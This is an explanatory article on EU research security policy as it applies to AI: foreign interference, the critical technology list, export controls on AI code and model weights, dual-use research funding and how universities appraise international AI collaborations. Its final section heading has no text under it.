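# EU research security policy and the treatment of AI as a critical technology

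## What the EU means by foreign interference and research security

The European Union's research security policy addresses the risks that universities and research institutes in its 27 member states face when they work with partners abroad. Knowledge may end up with a foreign army, researchers may come under pressure over what they study, and results may be used to violate people's rights. Most of the policy is guidance, but some of it sets conditions on EU research funding. In December 2026 the European Commission proposed a European Research Area Act (ERA Act), the law in which it had promised to anchor the policy. Artificial intelligence has been named in the policy since October 2023, when the Commission listed it as one of ten technology areas critical to the EU's economic security.

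EU officials at first used the term "foreign interference", but since 2024 they have mainly used "research security". The change matters particularly for AI researchers, because much of their work with foreign colleagues is open and legal.

### Who acts, and with what force

The Commission, the EU's executive, prepares the policy through its science department, the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, decides on the Commission's proposals, though most binding laws also need the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament. National governments keep sole responsibility for national security. The EU can define risks, but universities and institutes choose their own partners and so usually decide whether to take those risks. The *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security*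 (2024) describes research organisations and funders as "primarily responsible" for their international cooperation, with public authorities there to help.

The texts differ widely in force. A staff working document ranks lowest. The most relevant one here, the European Commission's *Tackling R&I Foreign Interference* (2022), opens with a notice that it is for information only and is not the Commission's official position. A Commission recommendation, such as the October 2023 technology list, is formal advice, but the Commission adopts it alone, so it commits no government. A Council recommendation is not binding either, but governments negotiate it, and all 27 voted for the one on research security in May 2024. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), a progress report, describes that recommendation as having "clear political significance" despite its lack of legal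 force. A regulation is law and applies directly in every member state. The EU already has one on exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation on enhancing research security* (2024) considered binding rules. It conceded that a directive or regulation would guarantee consistency across the Union, but held that such a law would be very difficult to write without infringing on national powers, academic freedom or the autonomy of universities. But in October 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, pledged to embed research security in law for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security* (2025). The European Parliament's *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* then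 called for a regulation rather than a weaker instrument. The Commission proposed one on 2 December 2026 (Mugur, 2026, *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*). The proposal is not yet binding, and Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, expect a "long path into EU law".

### The 2022 toolkit on foreign interference

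According to the European Commission's 2026 progress report, many people were confident after the Cold War that the world was moving towards democracy and that academic cooperation would speed this up. Instead, some authoritarian states became both more assertive and scientific front runners, a combination that had seemed inconceivable. The Commission responded in May 2021 with a communication, the Global Approach to research and innovation, which kept openness as the aim but coupled it with reciprocity and a level playing field. In September 2021 the Council committed to stronger measures against foreign interference, and two months later it put the subject on its 2022–2024 agenda for the European Research Area, the EU's project of a single market for research. The staff working document followed in January 2022.

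The European Commission defined foreign interference as activities "carried out by, or on behalf of, a foreign state-level actor" that are coercive, covert, deceptive or corrupting and contrary to the EU's sovereignty, values and interests. The definition requires improper means because all governments try to influence decisions that matter to them, and an ambassador who lobbies openly for a research agreement is practising diplomacy. An interfering state may want to obtain information unlawfully, sway decisions or undermine values it dislikes. Its tactics include political pressure, funding that creates dependence, hacking, disinformation and the recruitment of insiders. In one of the Commission's hypothetical examples, a foreign actor recruits a technology transfer officer and then blackmails the officer into sharing confidential research.

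The Commission divided the defence against foreign interference into four phases. In the awareness phase, people at every level learn what interference looks like. The prevention phase provides guidance on heading off suspected cases, the response phase calls for prompt action on confirmed ones, and the recovery phase deals with the damage. The practical measures cover values, governance, partnerships and cybersecurity.

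The starting point for protecting values is the Academic Freedom Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1. When a partner's country scores below 0.6, an institution could examine conditions in the country and at the partner itself, since a national score does not show local differences. It could also check its agreements for clauses that limit research or public speaking, and set up an emergency procedure for cases of harassment, detention or disappearance.

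The Commission suggested creating a Foreign Interference Committee or, preferably, giving its duties to an existing ethics or integrity committee, to spare staff more bureaucracy. The committee would investigate suspected cases and could end a collaboration if it found no satisfactory solution. A code of conduct would protect whistleblowers, especially doctoral students who report their own supervisors.

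The Commission recommended that before entering a partnership, a university should know its "crown jewels", the fields where it excels and which others may want. It should also read what the prospective partner publishes in its own language, because the English version often differs, and include an exit clause in the contract. The recommended cybersecurity measures include two-factor authentication, regular searches of public sources for leaked passwords, and alerts for unusual patterns such as frequent foreign travel or unexpectedly high funding. The Commission also recommended a risk assessment for researchers on sabbatical, who may keep access to their home network while working for someone else.

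All of this is voluntary, and few small universities could do all of it. The Commission acknowledged that some institutions lacked the knowledge and capacity or feared the cost, and advised them to pool resources. It supported its case with examples more than figures, and wrote of "a growing number of cases" of interference in partnerships without saying how many. One of the few figures it gave is that only 60% of joint projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, received the co-funding negotiated with the partner country. Failing to provide that money breaks a promise and is costly, but it is not interference unless a state acted coercively or deceitfully.

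The document, published ten months before ChatGPT, presents AI mainly as a tool that foreign actors might use to exploit Europe's open science, the practice of making publications, data and software freely available. It rarely presents AI as a field that needs protection. The Commission worried that machine learning could extract unforeseen discoveries from large collections of open material, and admitted that it did not yet know how far this would go. One remark in the cybersecurity chapter does apply to AI research itself. It says that a thief still needs an expensive laboratory to exploit a nanotechnology method, but may be able to use an algorithm at once, "as some cases with Artificial Intelligence show".

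The European Commission said more about dual use. It told researchers to check projects against the export control regulation and its list of controlled items, and held them responsible for considering every potential end-use and misuse of their work. It also warned that laboratory notes that seem harmless when released may later have military uses, and that a patient reader can piece together scattered fragments of information. The Commission saw no immediate disadvantage in open papers, partly because authors tend to hold back sensitive findings and peer reviewers could flag the rest. This reasoning is less convincing, because reviewers mostly judge whether a result is correct and new, and AI researchers often post their papers before peer review.

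Open science also shows that the risks the Commission described are, in effect, wider than its own definition of interference. Someone who downloads a public dataset has not deceived or coerced anyone. The Commission wrote that openness "challenges the concept of interference by foreign actors", since the information is available to everyone.

### Research security as the wider notion

Over the next two years the subject moved closer to economic and military policy. Parliament welcomed the toolkit in April 2022, and in June the Council adopted conclusions on international research cooperation that stressed risk management and security. During 2023 experts from 13 member states compared their national practices. In June 2023 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a European Economic Security Strategy, in which they promised measures on research security. The technology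 list followed in October. A public call for evidence drew 56 contributions, almost 40% of them from academic or research institutions. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council in January 2024, and ministers adopted an amended text on 23 May.

For the Council of the European Union, research security means anticipating and managing three kinds of risk:

- undesirable transfer of critical knowledge and technology that may affect the security of the EU or its member states, for instance by reaching a foreign military or intelligence service;
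- malign influence, where actors in third countries (all countries outside the EU) turn research to their own ends, for example to create disinformation or to make students and researchers censor themselves;
- ethical or integrity violations, where knowledge and technologies serve to suppress or undermine EU values and fundamental rights.

The ministers changed the European Commission's January 2024 draft before adopting it in May. They added intelligence purposes to the draft's mention of military ones, and replaced "countries of concern" with "third countries" in the wording on transfers, in keeping with a policy that applies the same test to partners from every country. The draft called certain lawful collaborations undesirable because they pose security and ethical concerns, but the adopted text says only that they "can pose" such concerns. The ministers kept the three headings, and when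 Zaharieva made her pledge in 2025, the news outlet Science|Business expected the future law to cover the same topics.

The definition of research security, unlike that of foreign interference, does not require a foreign state or improper conduct. The risk can come from a company, even when everyone in the project has obeyed the law. The Council of the European Union considered theft and coercion, but observed that those who target European researchers do so "more often exploiting seemingly bona fide international academic cooperation". The European Commission concluded in its 2026 report that applying the law is not enough, because a collaboration may be permissible and still undesirable.

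Calling something interference is an accusation that needs evidence of who acted and by what means. A judgement about research security is closer to a forecast. A university can make it before anything has gone wrong and without alleging bad faith, which helps when the partner is an honest scientist in a country with a dishonest government. The drawback is that the standard is vague. "Undesirable" has no legal threshold, so two universities may judge the same project differently, and a harmless project could be blocked on suspicion alone. Ministers tried to limit that danger by asking that safeguards be proportionate to the risk and discriminate against no one.

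The older term, "foreign interference", remains in use and fits part of the problem well. The European Commission's *Research Security* web page describes the 2022 toolkit as groundwork for what came later.

### Three cases

If intruders copy a dataset from a university network, it is a clear case of foreign interference when they work for a foreign state, but not when they are a criminal gang seeking a ransom. The university may be unable to tell which for a long time. The European Commission gave another ambiguous example in 2022. In 2013, a research assistant at the Medical College of Wisconsin stole vials of a patented cancer compound and copied 384 files to a personal laptop. The Commission presented the assistant as having ties to a foreign actor, but the uses it described for the material, publication and grant applications, could equally be those of an ambitious individual.

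Whether a data theft is a research security problem depends less on whom the thief works for than on what the data can be used to do. Satellite images labelled to train a model to spot military vehicles would almost certainly count as critical knowledge whose loss affects security, while a set of dental X-rays probably would not. Research security, the newer concept, is therefore broader than foreign interference in some respects but not all. A state that steals strategically harmless data has interfered, but the theft fits poorly under the research security category of undesirable transfer.

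If a doctoral student drops a chapter on internet censorship after officials at home have visited her parents, a state has coerced her. This is interference, and also malign influence in the Council's sense. The two concepts can differ when no officials are involved. For example, an institute might draw half its budget from one foreign company, and its staff might quietly avoid subjects that could annoy that company. Nobody has threatened them, and perhaps no government is involved. Little about this case suggests interference, but the European Commission expressly counts overdependence on a single funder as a risk to research integrity. In both cases, silence alone proves little because, as the toolkit acknowledged, scholars sometimes censor themselves to protect colleagues abroad or to keep access to important data.

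In the last case, a computer scientist in the EU and a colleague elsewhere develop a method for recognising the same person across many cameras, and publish it jointly with the approval of both universities. Three years later, the police in the colleague's country use it to follow dissidents. If the colleague had concealed a police contract from the start on the state's behalf, the deception would make this interference. It is not interference if both researchers acted in good faith, but it still falls under the Council's third heading, because the technology is being used to suppress fundamental rights. The January 2024 draft covered such abuse "whether in the EU or elsewhere". Ministers dropped that phrase but added no geographical limit, so the case presumably still counts.

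The police could have read the paper with or without a European co-author, so refusing to collaborate would have done little to keep the method from them if it had been published anyway. But a joint project usually passes on more than its paper contains, including working code, data, practical techniques that are never published, and people who know how to use them. The Council of the European Union includes know-how in its definition of critical knowledge. By choosing its partners, a university has some control over who gets that know-how, and more than it has over who gets the published method.

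## Why AI is listed as a critical technology, and how that differs from dual use

The European Commission's list of critical technologies came from economic policy. In its Economic Security Strategy of June 2023, the Commission proposed to promote the EU's competitiveness, protect against risks, and form partnerships with as many countries as possible. The strategy named four kinds of risk: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, technology leakage, and the use of economic dependence as a weapon. The list is part of the work on technology leakage, according to the Commission's press release *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023).

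### The ten areas and the entry for AI

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), Recommendation (EU) 2023/2113, lists ten areas: advanced semiconductors; artificial intelligence; quantum technologies; biotechnologies; connectivity, navigation and digital technologies; advanced sensing; space and propulsion; energy; robotics and autonomous systems; and advanced materials, manufacturing and recycling.

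The AI entry in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) has four lines: high-performance computing; cloud and edge computing (edge computing processes data close to where a device collects it); data analytics; and computer vision, language processing and object recognition. The Commission described these as likely starting points for a risk assessment, not a complete list. The entry was published ten months after the release of ChatGPT but doesn't mention generative AI or large models by name, though "language processing" presumably includes both.

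The entry is very broad. "Data analytics" could describe work in almost any department that handles numbers. Some AI research also overlaps with other areas on the list, since processors come under semiconductors, cyber-surveillance under digital technologies, and drones and "AI-enabled systems" under robotics. Officials can use the entry to see roughly where to look, but it gives a university little help in deciding which of its AI projects need protection.

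### The three criteria applied to AI

The Commission selected the areas using three criteria from the June strategy. One is a technology's "enabling and transformative nature", meaning its potential to greatly raise performance or change whole sectors. AI easily meets this criterion. For example, a single method for finding objects in images can serve radiologists, farmers and factory inspectors. But so many technologies meet the criterion that it excludes little on its own.

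Another criterion is the risk of "civil and military fusion". The Commission considered whether a technology is relevant to both sectors and could advance both, and whether some uses could undermine peace and security. For example, engineers can retrain an object recognition model that counts lorries in satellite images to count tanks. In some countries the state deliberately merges civilian and military research, so a civilian partner may have little control over where its results go. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, singled out this criterion when presenting the list.

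The remaining criterion is the risk that someone will use the technology to violate human rights. AI may fit this criterion better than the others, since police can use face recognition to identify protesters and language processing to search private messages for dissent. But in its short justification for AI, the European Commission wrote only of "a wide range of dual-use applications" and "huge transformative potential". It did not mention human rights there or in its reasons for the other three areas it put first.

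The Commission considered those four priority areas (AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnologies) "highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks" of technology leakage. It referred to a first internal analysis but published no scores or comparisons, so readers cannot check the ranking. The ranking is at least plausible for AI software, because anyone with access can copy code or a trained model almost for free. That reasoning is much weaker for high-performance computing, because a rival would also need the machines.

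### An assessment without published findings

The Commission wanted to assess the four priority areas with member states by the end of 2023. For each weakness, officials were to estimate the possible damage and its likelihood, considering who might exploit it, where supply depended on a few producers, and how the EU compared with others. They were not to single out countries. Companies could contribute in confidence, and the Commission said it would classify the final document "appropriately".

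The assessments took longer than planned. In May 2024 the Council of the European Union still referred to their outcome "when finalised". In June 2025 *Six critical technologies under EU scrutiny for economic security risks* (Pandiello, 2025) described the assessment of the four areas as ongoing and reported that the other six would also come under scrutiny. The European Commission did not write that the four "have already been assessed" until December 2025, in *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), a joint communication with the foreign policy chief.

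That communication includes a worked example for quantum technology, in which foreign entities seek European know-how through investments, acquisitions or research partnerships, but it contains no findings or equivalent example for AI. Nine months later, *De-risky business* (2026), a review of the process by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), lists four assessments as completed and six as outstanding. People the agency consulted said the first round had shown the importance of clear methods, good coordination and access to information. The next round appears to concentrate on selected segments of each technology.

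The list still had the same ten areas in September 2026, although the Commission had called it a "living document". The Commission has promised to update and deepen the existing assessments.

There is a good argument for secrecy, since a catalogue of Europe's weak points would help anyone planning to exploit them. But the Council of the European Union also asked governments to pay specific attention to the assessment results when dealing with international research cooperation. Officials may be able to do so, while a university has little more to go on than the four lines in the annex. Outsiders cannot check which branches of AI the assessors found most sensitive, or whether they found any especially sensitive.

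Listing a technology as critical does not by itself ban anything or create a licence requirement. A computer scientist in Lisbon does not need permission to work with a colleague in Seoul just because they study machine vision. The European Commission wrote that the list did not imply it would use any particular instrument. Any later measures were to be proportionate and precise, and could promote a technology or share it with partners as well as protect it. The listing of AI could therefore lead to more funding for an AI laboratory or to more restrictions on its work.

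### Critical knowledge and controlled items

In 2024, the Council of the European Union defined research security using the term "critical knowledge and technology", which is broader than "listed technology". It includes know-how in emerging and disruptive areas and in domains that are key to the EU's competitiveness, social welfare and security, where too much dependence on third countries is undesirable. The term includes research with dual-use potential but is not limited to it. For example, a model that predicts which drug candidates will fail might qualify for its economic and medical value even if it has no military use.

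No list settles what counts as critical knowledge, so universities have to judge for themselves. The wording makes this harder because it combines two concerns, dependence on others for technology Europe lacks and leakage of technology Europe already has. A European laboratory that is years behind its foreign partner may be working in a critical domain and still have almost nothing to leak.

Export control law is narrower than the other two notions and, unlike them, binding. In Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which governs exports of dual-use items, "dual-use" also covers items that can help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters normally need a licence from their national authority only if the item matches a technical description in the regulation's Annex I. The annex has ten categories, including computers, sensors and lasers, and aerospace, but none for AI. An AI program needs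 a licence if it matches a listed description, such as software for a certain kind of sensor, but not simply because it uses machine learning.

Even an unlisted item needs an export licence if the authorities inform the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities. A similar rule covers unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and it could apply to some AI systems.

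Under the regulation, a researcher exports controlled software or technology by emailing it to someone outside the EU or making it available to them electronically, for instance in a shared folder. Describing controlled technology in enough detail over the telephone can also count. AI researchers normally collaborate through such intangible technology transfers. Separate rules on technical assistance cover training and passing on working knowledge, even to a visitor from a third country who is temporarily in the EU. Assistance needs a licence only when it relates to listed items and the authorities have warned of one of the dangerous uses. If the provider knows of such a use, the duty to notify also applies.

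Annex I also contains exemptions that protect much academic work. The controls on technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item, do not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research, or the minimum information needed for a patent application. Information is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on further dissemination, and ordinary copyright does not count as such a restriction. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim.

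The exemption for basic research suits physics better than AI. Many machine learning papers report a system that performs a practical task better than the last one, so it may be hard to call the work basic research. The software note in Annex I exempts programs in the public domain and certain mass-market products, but not basic research. If unpublished code matches an entry on the control list, a researcher may therefore need a licence to send it abroad, even when sharing the ideas behind it requires none.

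Policymakers recognised that researchers needed more help with these rules. In 2024 the Council of the European Union asked governments to take national measures on intangible technology transfer and the Commission to prepare guidance where necessary. In December 2025 the European Commission noted that countries were implementing and enforcing dual-use controls in increasingly fragmented ways. It announced that it would evaluate the whole regulation, consulting research institutes, academics and industry.

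### A vision algorithm, targeting code and open weights

Suppose a team publishes an algorithm that tracks moving objects in video, in full and without restrictions. The algorithm falls within the AI entry on the Commission's list, and the team's expertise may well be critical knowledge. But the published method is in the public domain, so explaining it to a colleague abroad requires no licence under the controls on technology. If the colleague then asks for an unpublished version tuned to a particular military sensor, the exemption does not cover that version, and the team has to check the control list again.

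Unpublished code that lets a drone select and follow a target is much more serious. It belongs to two listed areas, AI and robotics, and almost any university would regard it as critical knowledge. But it may not be dual use. If the programmers designed it specially for military use, it probably counts as military equipment, which member states control under separate national laws. If they wrote it to follow wildlife, they must check it against Annex I and, if it isn't listed, consider who will receive it. Giving a colleague in a third country access to the code repository could be an export, even if the colleague never downloads anything.

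Openly released model weights are the hardest of these cases. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A language model clearly falls under the AI entry, but it is less clear whether its weights are critical knowledge, because a European model that everyone can use might reduce the dependence that worries ministers. Under export law, the weights could need a licence only if they match an entry on the control list or one of the rules on dangerous uses applies. They are neither a conventional program nor a description of how to build something, so it is unclear whether they would count as software or as technology.

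Once weights are available without restrictions, the public domain exemption should apply to later transfers. Weights released under terms that limit redistribution may not qualify. Uploading a controlled file for the whole world to download looks like an export itself, and the file is not yet public when the developer decides to upload it. A developer in doubt should ask the national authority before release, because no one can recall the copies afterwards.

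### "Dual use by default"

Dual use is a reason for control in export law, but it has become a reason for support in research funding. On 24 January 2024 the Commission presented its draft recommendation on research security in the same package as a white paper on promoting dual-use technologies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to strengthen promotion of dual-use technologies*. The Commission was asking researchers to be more careful with knowledge of military value while looking for ways to produce more of it. Those aims are compatible, but using "dual use" for both causes confusion.

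The Commission then announced that the research programme for 2028–2034 would be "dual use by default". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing Horizon Europe* (2025), published that July, says more mildly that the programme "may support dual-use actions". The proposal would also let the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that funds start-ups and other innovative companies, support projects with a focus on defence. More broadly, the Commission argues that Europe needs to invest more in its own security. In its December 2025 communication, it listed rigid rules and fragmented capital markets, which hold back start-ups with dual-use technologies, among the risks to Europe's industrial base.

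An expert group chaired by Manuel Heitor argued in a September 2024 report that a strict division between civil and dual-use research no longer makes sense (quoted in Council of the European Union, *EU research and innovation for dual use, security and defence*, 2025). The group said that technologies such as AI and the internet are everywhere, and that modern armies need almost everything, including research on health and nutrition. It also argued that since military spending will rise anyway, European research should benefit from it.

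The group was right that a civil-only rule is hard to apply to a field like AI, where a hospital and an army may use the same model. But its argument also makes the term "dual use" lose most of its usefulness. If nutrition research counts as dual use, a university can't tell from the label how dangerous a project is.

Sergiu-Matei Lucaci of the European University Association (EUA) made a similar objection in *Research security and universities* in December 2025. He wrote that Europe is "nowhere near a shared definition of dual use" and that governments interpret the concept differently. Internationally, dual use has usually been an exception, associated with chemical and biological warfare or weapons of mass destruction. Lucaci feared that making it the default would lead universities to see all knowledge as a potential weapon and avoid risks instead of managing them.

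The export regulation contains a legal definition of dual use that applies in all 27 member states, so the claim about definitions, taken literally, goes too far. But that definition was written for items crossing a border. A funder cannot use it to decide whether a four-year project on language models is dual use before the researchers have built anything, so the claim does hold for funding decisions.

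Research ministers discussed the plan on 30 September 2025 and accepted dual-use projects "in a limited and reasoned way", with conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. In June 2026 they agreed a negotiating position, summarised in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). The position makes "dual-use by design" one of the programme's general principles, adds a definition of research security, and caps the share of innovation funding that can go to defence projects. It is partial because it leaves out provisions that depend on the EU's next long-term budget.

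The cap did not satisfy universities. EUA (2026) objected that the text provides for dedicated dual-use calls but also allows dual-use activities elsewhere in the programme, which could erode the programme's civil character. It wanted to limit dual-use activities to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, and it opposed any defence-only projects. This proposal would not settle what dual use means, but applicants would know when they were applying to a dual-use call.

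Parliament's research committee adopted its own position on 10 November 2026, two months later than planned. *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes changes mainly to the budget, which the committee wants to raise from €175 billion to €200 billion, and to expert advice on priorities. The full Parliament still had to approve the position, and negotiations could not start until governments had agreed a complete mandate, including the overall funding.

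Part of the change already applies to companies. In June 2026 the Commission opened existing European Innovation Council schemes to start-ups and smaller firms whose technologies have both civil and defence uses. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) gives AI as one example of these technologies. These firms can apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million.

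## How an AI collaboration is to be appraised, and by whom

A university cannot work out from the technology list or the export rules alone whether to accept a particular partner. For that decision the Council of the European Union recommended a risk appraisal, which looks at four factors together:

- the university itself: its strengths and weaknesses in relation to the project, including any financial dependence;
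- the research field: whether the project involves critical knowledge and technology, or methods, data or facilities that are sensitive for security or fundamental rights;
- the country where the partner works, or from which someone owns or controls it: for example, whether it is under sanctions, has a poor record on human rights or the rule of law, limits academic freedom, or aggressively merges civil and military research;
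- the partner organisation: whether it is under sanctions or has military links, who its researchers are affiliated with, and what it intends to do with the results.

The combination of factors determines the level of risk, but ministers set no weights, scores or thresholds. The European Commission adds the technology readiness level to its own version of the list, which measures how close a technology is to practical use. Companies outside the EU also count as partners, and a European firm with foreign owners calls for an appraisal too.

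### An invented example

Suppose a computer vision laboratory at an EU university wants to work with a foreign university for three years. They plan to develop software that detects people through smoke in drone footage, so that fire brigades can reach them sooner. The partner would supply most of the footage, send two doctoral students and pay a third of the laboratory's staff costs. The partner also runs a research institute with its country's air force. That country has little academic freedom and deliberately merges civil and military research, but is not under EU sanctions.

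All four factors raise concern. The laboratory would struggle to pay its staff if the partner left, so it might hesitate to object if something went wrong. Computer vision is on the Commission's list, and software that finds a firefighter in smoke can also find a soldier. The state could direct the results to its armed forces, and the partner already has a channel for passing them on. The university should treat the project as high-risk, even if everyone involved wants to help fire brigades.

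| If only this changed | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The laboratory pays all its own staff | Still high. It can walk away more easily, but the air force could still get the software. |
| The teams study why image classifiers make mistakes, using public data, and publish everything | Much lower. The partner learns little that it could not read anyway, though the visiting students might still see other work. |
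| The partner's country is a democracy with strong academic freedom | Lower, but not low. The military institute remains, so the university still has to ask who will use the software. |
| The partner has no military institute | Somewhat lower. The state may still pass the results to its armed forces. |

Another university could reasonably reach different judgements. In this case, changing the topic lowers the risk more than changing the partner would, and is also easier for the laboratory.

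The original project might still go ahead with safeguards. The laboratory would start with due diligence, meaning a check on the partner's background, affiliations and intentions. Researchers can do some of this by searching published papers, which list co-authors and often funders, and might show whether the partner's professor works with air force engineers.

A professor who needs the partner's money should not make the final decision alone. The Council of the European Union recommended escalating worrying cases to a higher level of management. At the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, for example, schools and divisions assess cases before sending them to an advisory board chaired by the security manager. The advisory board passes unresolved or complex cases to a governing board.

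If management is willing to continue, it needs a partnership agreement that covers EU values, academic freedom, reciprocity and the handling of results, including licences and spin-off companies. The laboratory could ask for a ban on military use and turn down the funding for staff so that it can afford to leave. The agreement should also set out an exit strategy in case the partner breaks its terms.

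An exit clause protects software poorly, because leaving a project does not recover copies already shared. Limiting access from the start is more useful. The Council recommended separating sensitive laboratories, data and systems, both physically and virtually, and granting access on a "strict need-to-know basis". The visiting students could use a repository that holds only the project's code, without access to the group's other models or unpublished data. The laboratory would still have to check the export rules before sharing anything. If the partner refuses to say who will use the software, the university should decline.

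### Who is responsible for what

The Council of the European Union addressed its recommendation to governments and the Commission, and asked governments to "encourage and support" universities in following it. Governments may also set stricter rules.

Besides appraising projects, universities should put someone in charge of research security and train their staff, for example by teaching recruiters to spot worrying applications for posts in critical fields. Publications should disclose funding and affiliations. Universities should also check foreign talent programmes and sponsored equipment, which for an AI group might include donated processors, for undesirable obligations. They should protect foreign researchers and students from coercion by their home states.

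Funders should make security part of the application, so that applicants consider a partner's possible hidden agenda before they start. They need to appraise only the selected projects that raise concern, without delaying grants unnecessarily. They should also track incidents and act when someone breaks the conditions.

Governments should provide advice, put universities in touch with intelligence agencies, and test how well the sector copes with simulated incidents. They should also bring together officials responsible for research, trade, foreign affairs and security. The Commission's task is mostly to support everyone else with guidance, information about foreign partners and a shared online platform. It must also report on progress every two years.

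### The same test for every country

Ministers attached principles to these tasks. They wrote that the objective is "to manage rather than to avoid risk", and asked for proportionate safeguards that do not discriminate against anyone, even indirectly. They also wrote that universities should govern themselves within the law and accept that academic freedom brings responsibility, and that measures should not be used to disguise protectionism.

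Policies should also be country-agnostic, meaning that they apply the same test to every country instead of deciding in advance which ones are dangerous. The partner's country is still one of the four factors considered. The European Commission reasoned that officials who concentrate on a few countries may overlook threats from others, and that general suspicion of a country can easily lead to discrimination against people from it. But the Commission also called for threat analysis specific to countries or even to individual actors, because safeguards can be more precise when the threat is better understood.

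These two ideas are difficult to keep apart when screening people. Aalborg University in Denmark checks new employees and guests, focusing on countries under EU sanctions and those that Danish intelligence identifies as threats. It assesses each case separately, including which laboratories the person would enter, and the dean decides. The Dutch government has proposed a law to screen anyone who seeks access to high-risk knowledge, whatever their nationality. The Dutch plan fits the principle better, but would probably mean screening many people who pose no risk.

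### Uneven progress

The Commission published its first progress report, the Research Security Monitor 2025, on 27 February 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Its staff gathered information on all 27 member states in the first half of 2025, using existing documents and a limited number of interviews, though Croatia gave no input. They aimed to highlight interesting initiatives rather than gaps, and published no EU-wide totals.

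The European Commission distinguished five phases of policy: initial, exploratory, implementation, integration and maintenance. A country in the initial phase reacts to incidents, while one in the maintenance phase regularly tests and updates its safeguards. Many countries are in the exploratory or implementation phase, and only a few have gone further.

The national figures show how much the starting points differ:

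- In Austria, all 23 public universities agreed to name a contact person by 2025, analyse their risks by 2026, and introduce and evaluate measures by 2027. More than 70 universities and research organisations belong to a support network.
- In the Netherlands, a national contact point has advised researchers since 2022, often within two weeks. Delft University of Technology also has its own team, which handles around 700 queries a year, or about three every working day.
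- In Italy, more than 80% of universities answered a government survey in 2024, and the findings prompted a national framework.
- Spain commissioned an action plan only in July 2025 and expects to carry it out between 2027 and 2030.

Countries also differ in who makes the final decision. Since 2022 the French National Research Agency has sent every project with a non-EU public partner or a foreign private partner to a security official at the research ministry, whose negative opinion rules out funding. In Flanders, applicants to the research funder FWO use an assessment tool to answer ten questions about the topic, country and partner with "yes", "possibly" or "no". The tool classifies countries automatically from international indices, and its assessment of the field draws partly on the EU's list of critical technologies. The university can start a high-risk project once it has formally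 confirmed that it knows the risks and will reduce them.

The ministry could therefore deny the smoke project French funding, while a Flemish university might be able to accept the risk itself, unless the partner were one that FWO excludes outright. The Commission found that most other funders were still at an early, largely exploratory stage. Some ask applicants to assess their own risks but do not always check the answers.

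Such differences make it possible to avoid the safeguards. In a hypothetical case from the Commission, a researcher fails to get EU funding for a quantum project with a partner close to a foreign military, then applies to a national funder. Even if that funder also refuses, the partner can offer to pay for everything, leaving only the researcher's university able to stop the project.

The Commission concluded that the 2024 recommendation was "impactful". That is plausible for countries that had barely started, but some of the best examples predate it. France introduced its legal protection for sensitive research in 2011, and the Technical University of Denmark has required a risk questionnaire for international collaborations since 2020. The Commission acknowledged that the recommendation sped up work already under way in several countries.

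### The promised centre, platform and resilience test

At a conference in Brussels on 28 October 2025, Zaharieva announced three new forms of EU support, Science|Business reported. One was a European Centre of Expertise on Research Security within the Commission. According to the Commission, the centre would study threats and how well safeguards work, develop training and practical tools, and connect experts across Europe. The Commission planned to open the centre's core services around mid-2026.

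The due diligence platform would be a secure website with reliable information about foreign research institutes. It could save the laboratory in the example much searching, and dozens of universities would not each have to investigate the same partner. The Commission expected a pilot version at the end of 2026.

The third initiative was a common method that governments could choose to use for testing the resilience of universities and research institutes. The method and a guidance note on risk appraisal were both due in 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has met any of these dates.

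### Whether researchers can judge the risk

One objection is that the policy expects too much of researchers. A specialist in computer vision knows what the software can do, but probably not how a foreign air force organises its research. Intelligence agencies may know this, but cannot always share it. The European Commission found that many funders had neither in-house security experts nor access to outside ones. Some governments are trying to help. Portugal's security service set up a unit for science and technology in March 2025, and Denmark's holds a regular forum with representatives of all the country's universities.

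It is also unclear who is liable if an appraisal turns out to be wrong. Ministers made universities primarily responsible, but did not say what should happen to a university or a professor after an honest mistake. The Dutch contact point's advice is non-binding, and a university that follows it remains responsible. The contact point does not answer questions about individuals, so it could not advise on the two doctoral students in the example.

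A written appraisal could be used against the laboratory if it showed that the laboratory knew of a military use it should have reported under export law. A cautious university may therefore avoid whole countries instead of managing the risk.

More detailed central rules would remove some of this uncertainty, but they would add paperwork and leave universities with less freedom to choose. Science Europe (2026), an association of research funders and research organisations, argued that the EU should legislate only where necessary and should not add rules in areas of academic self-governance where existing initiatives are making progress. Central rules for AI would also be hard to write, because a rule covering all computer vision would catch many harmless projects, while one naming particular methods would soon be out of date.

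The objection is stronger on liability than on expertise. Governments can provide training and advice without a new law, as the Dutch have done, but advice cannot settle who is liable. A short legal rule could protect universities that appraise a project properly and follow official advice, without telling them which partners to choose. By late November 2026 the debate had largely turned to such practical matters. Garrison wrote in *From policy to practice* (2026) that the question was increasingly how to make research security work without undermining openness, rather than whether it mattered.

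### From recommendation to law

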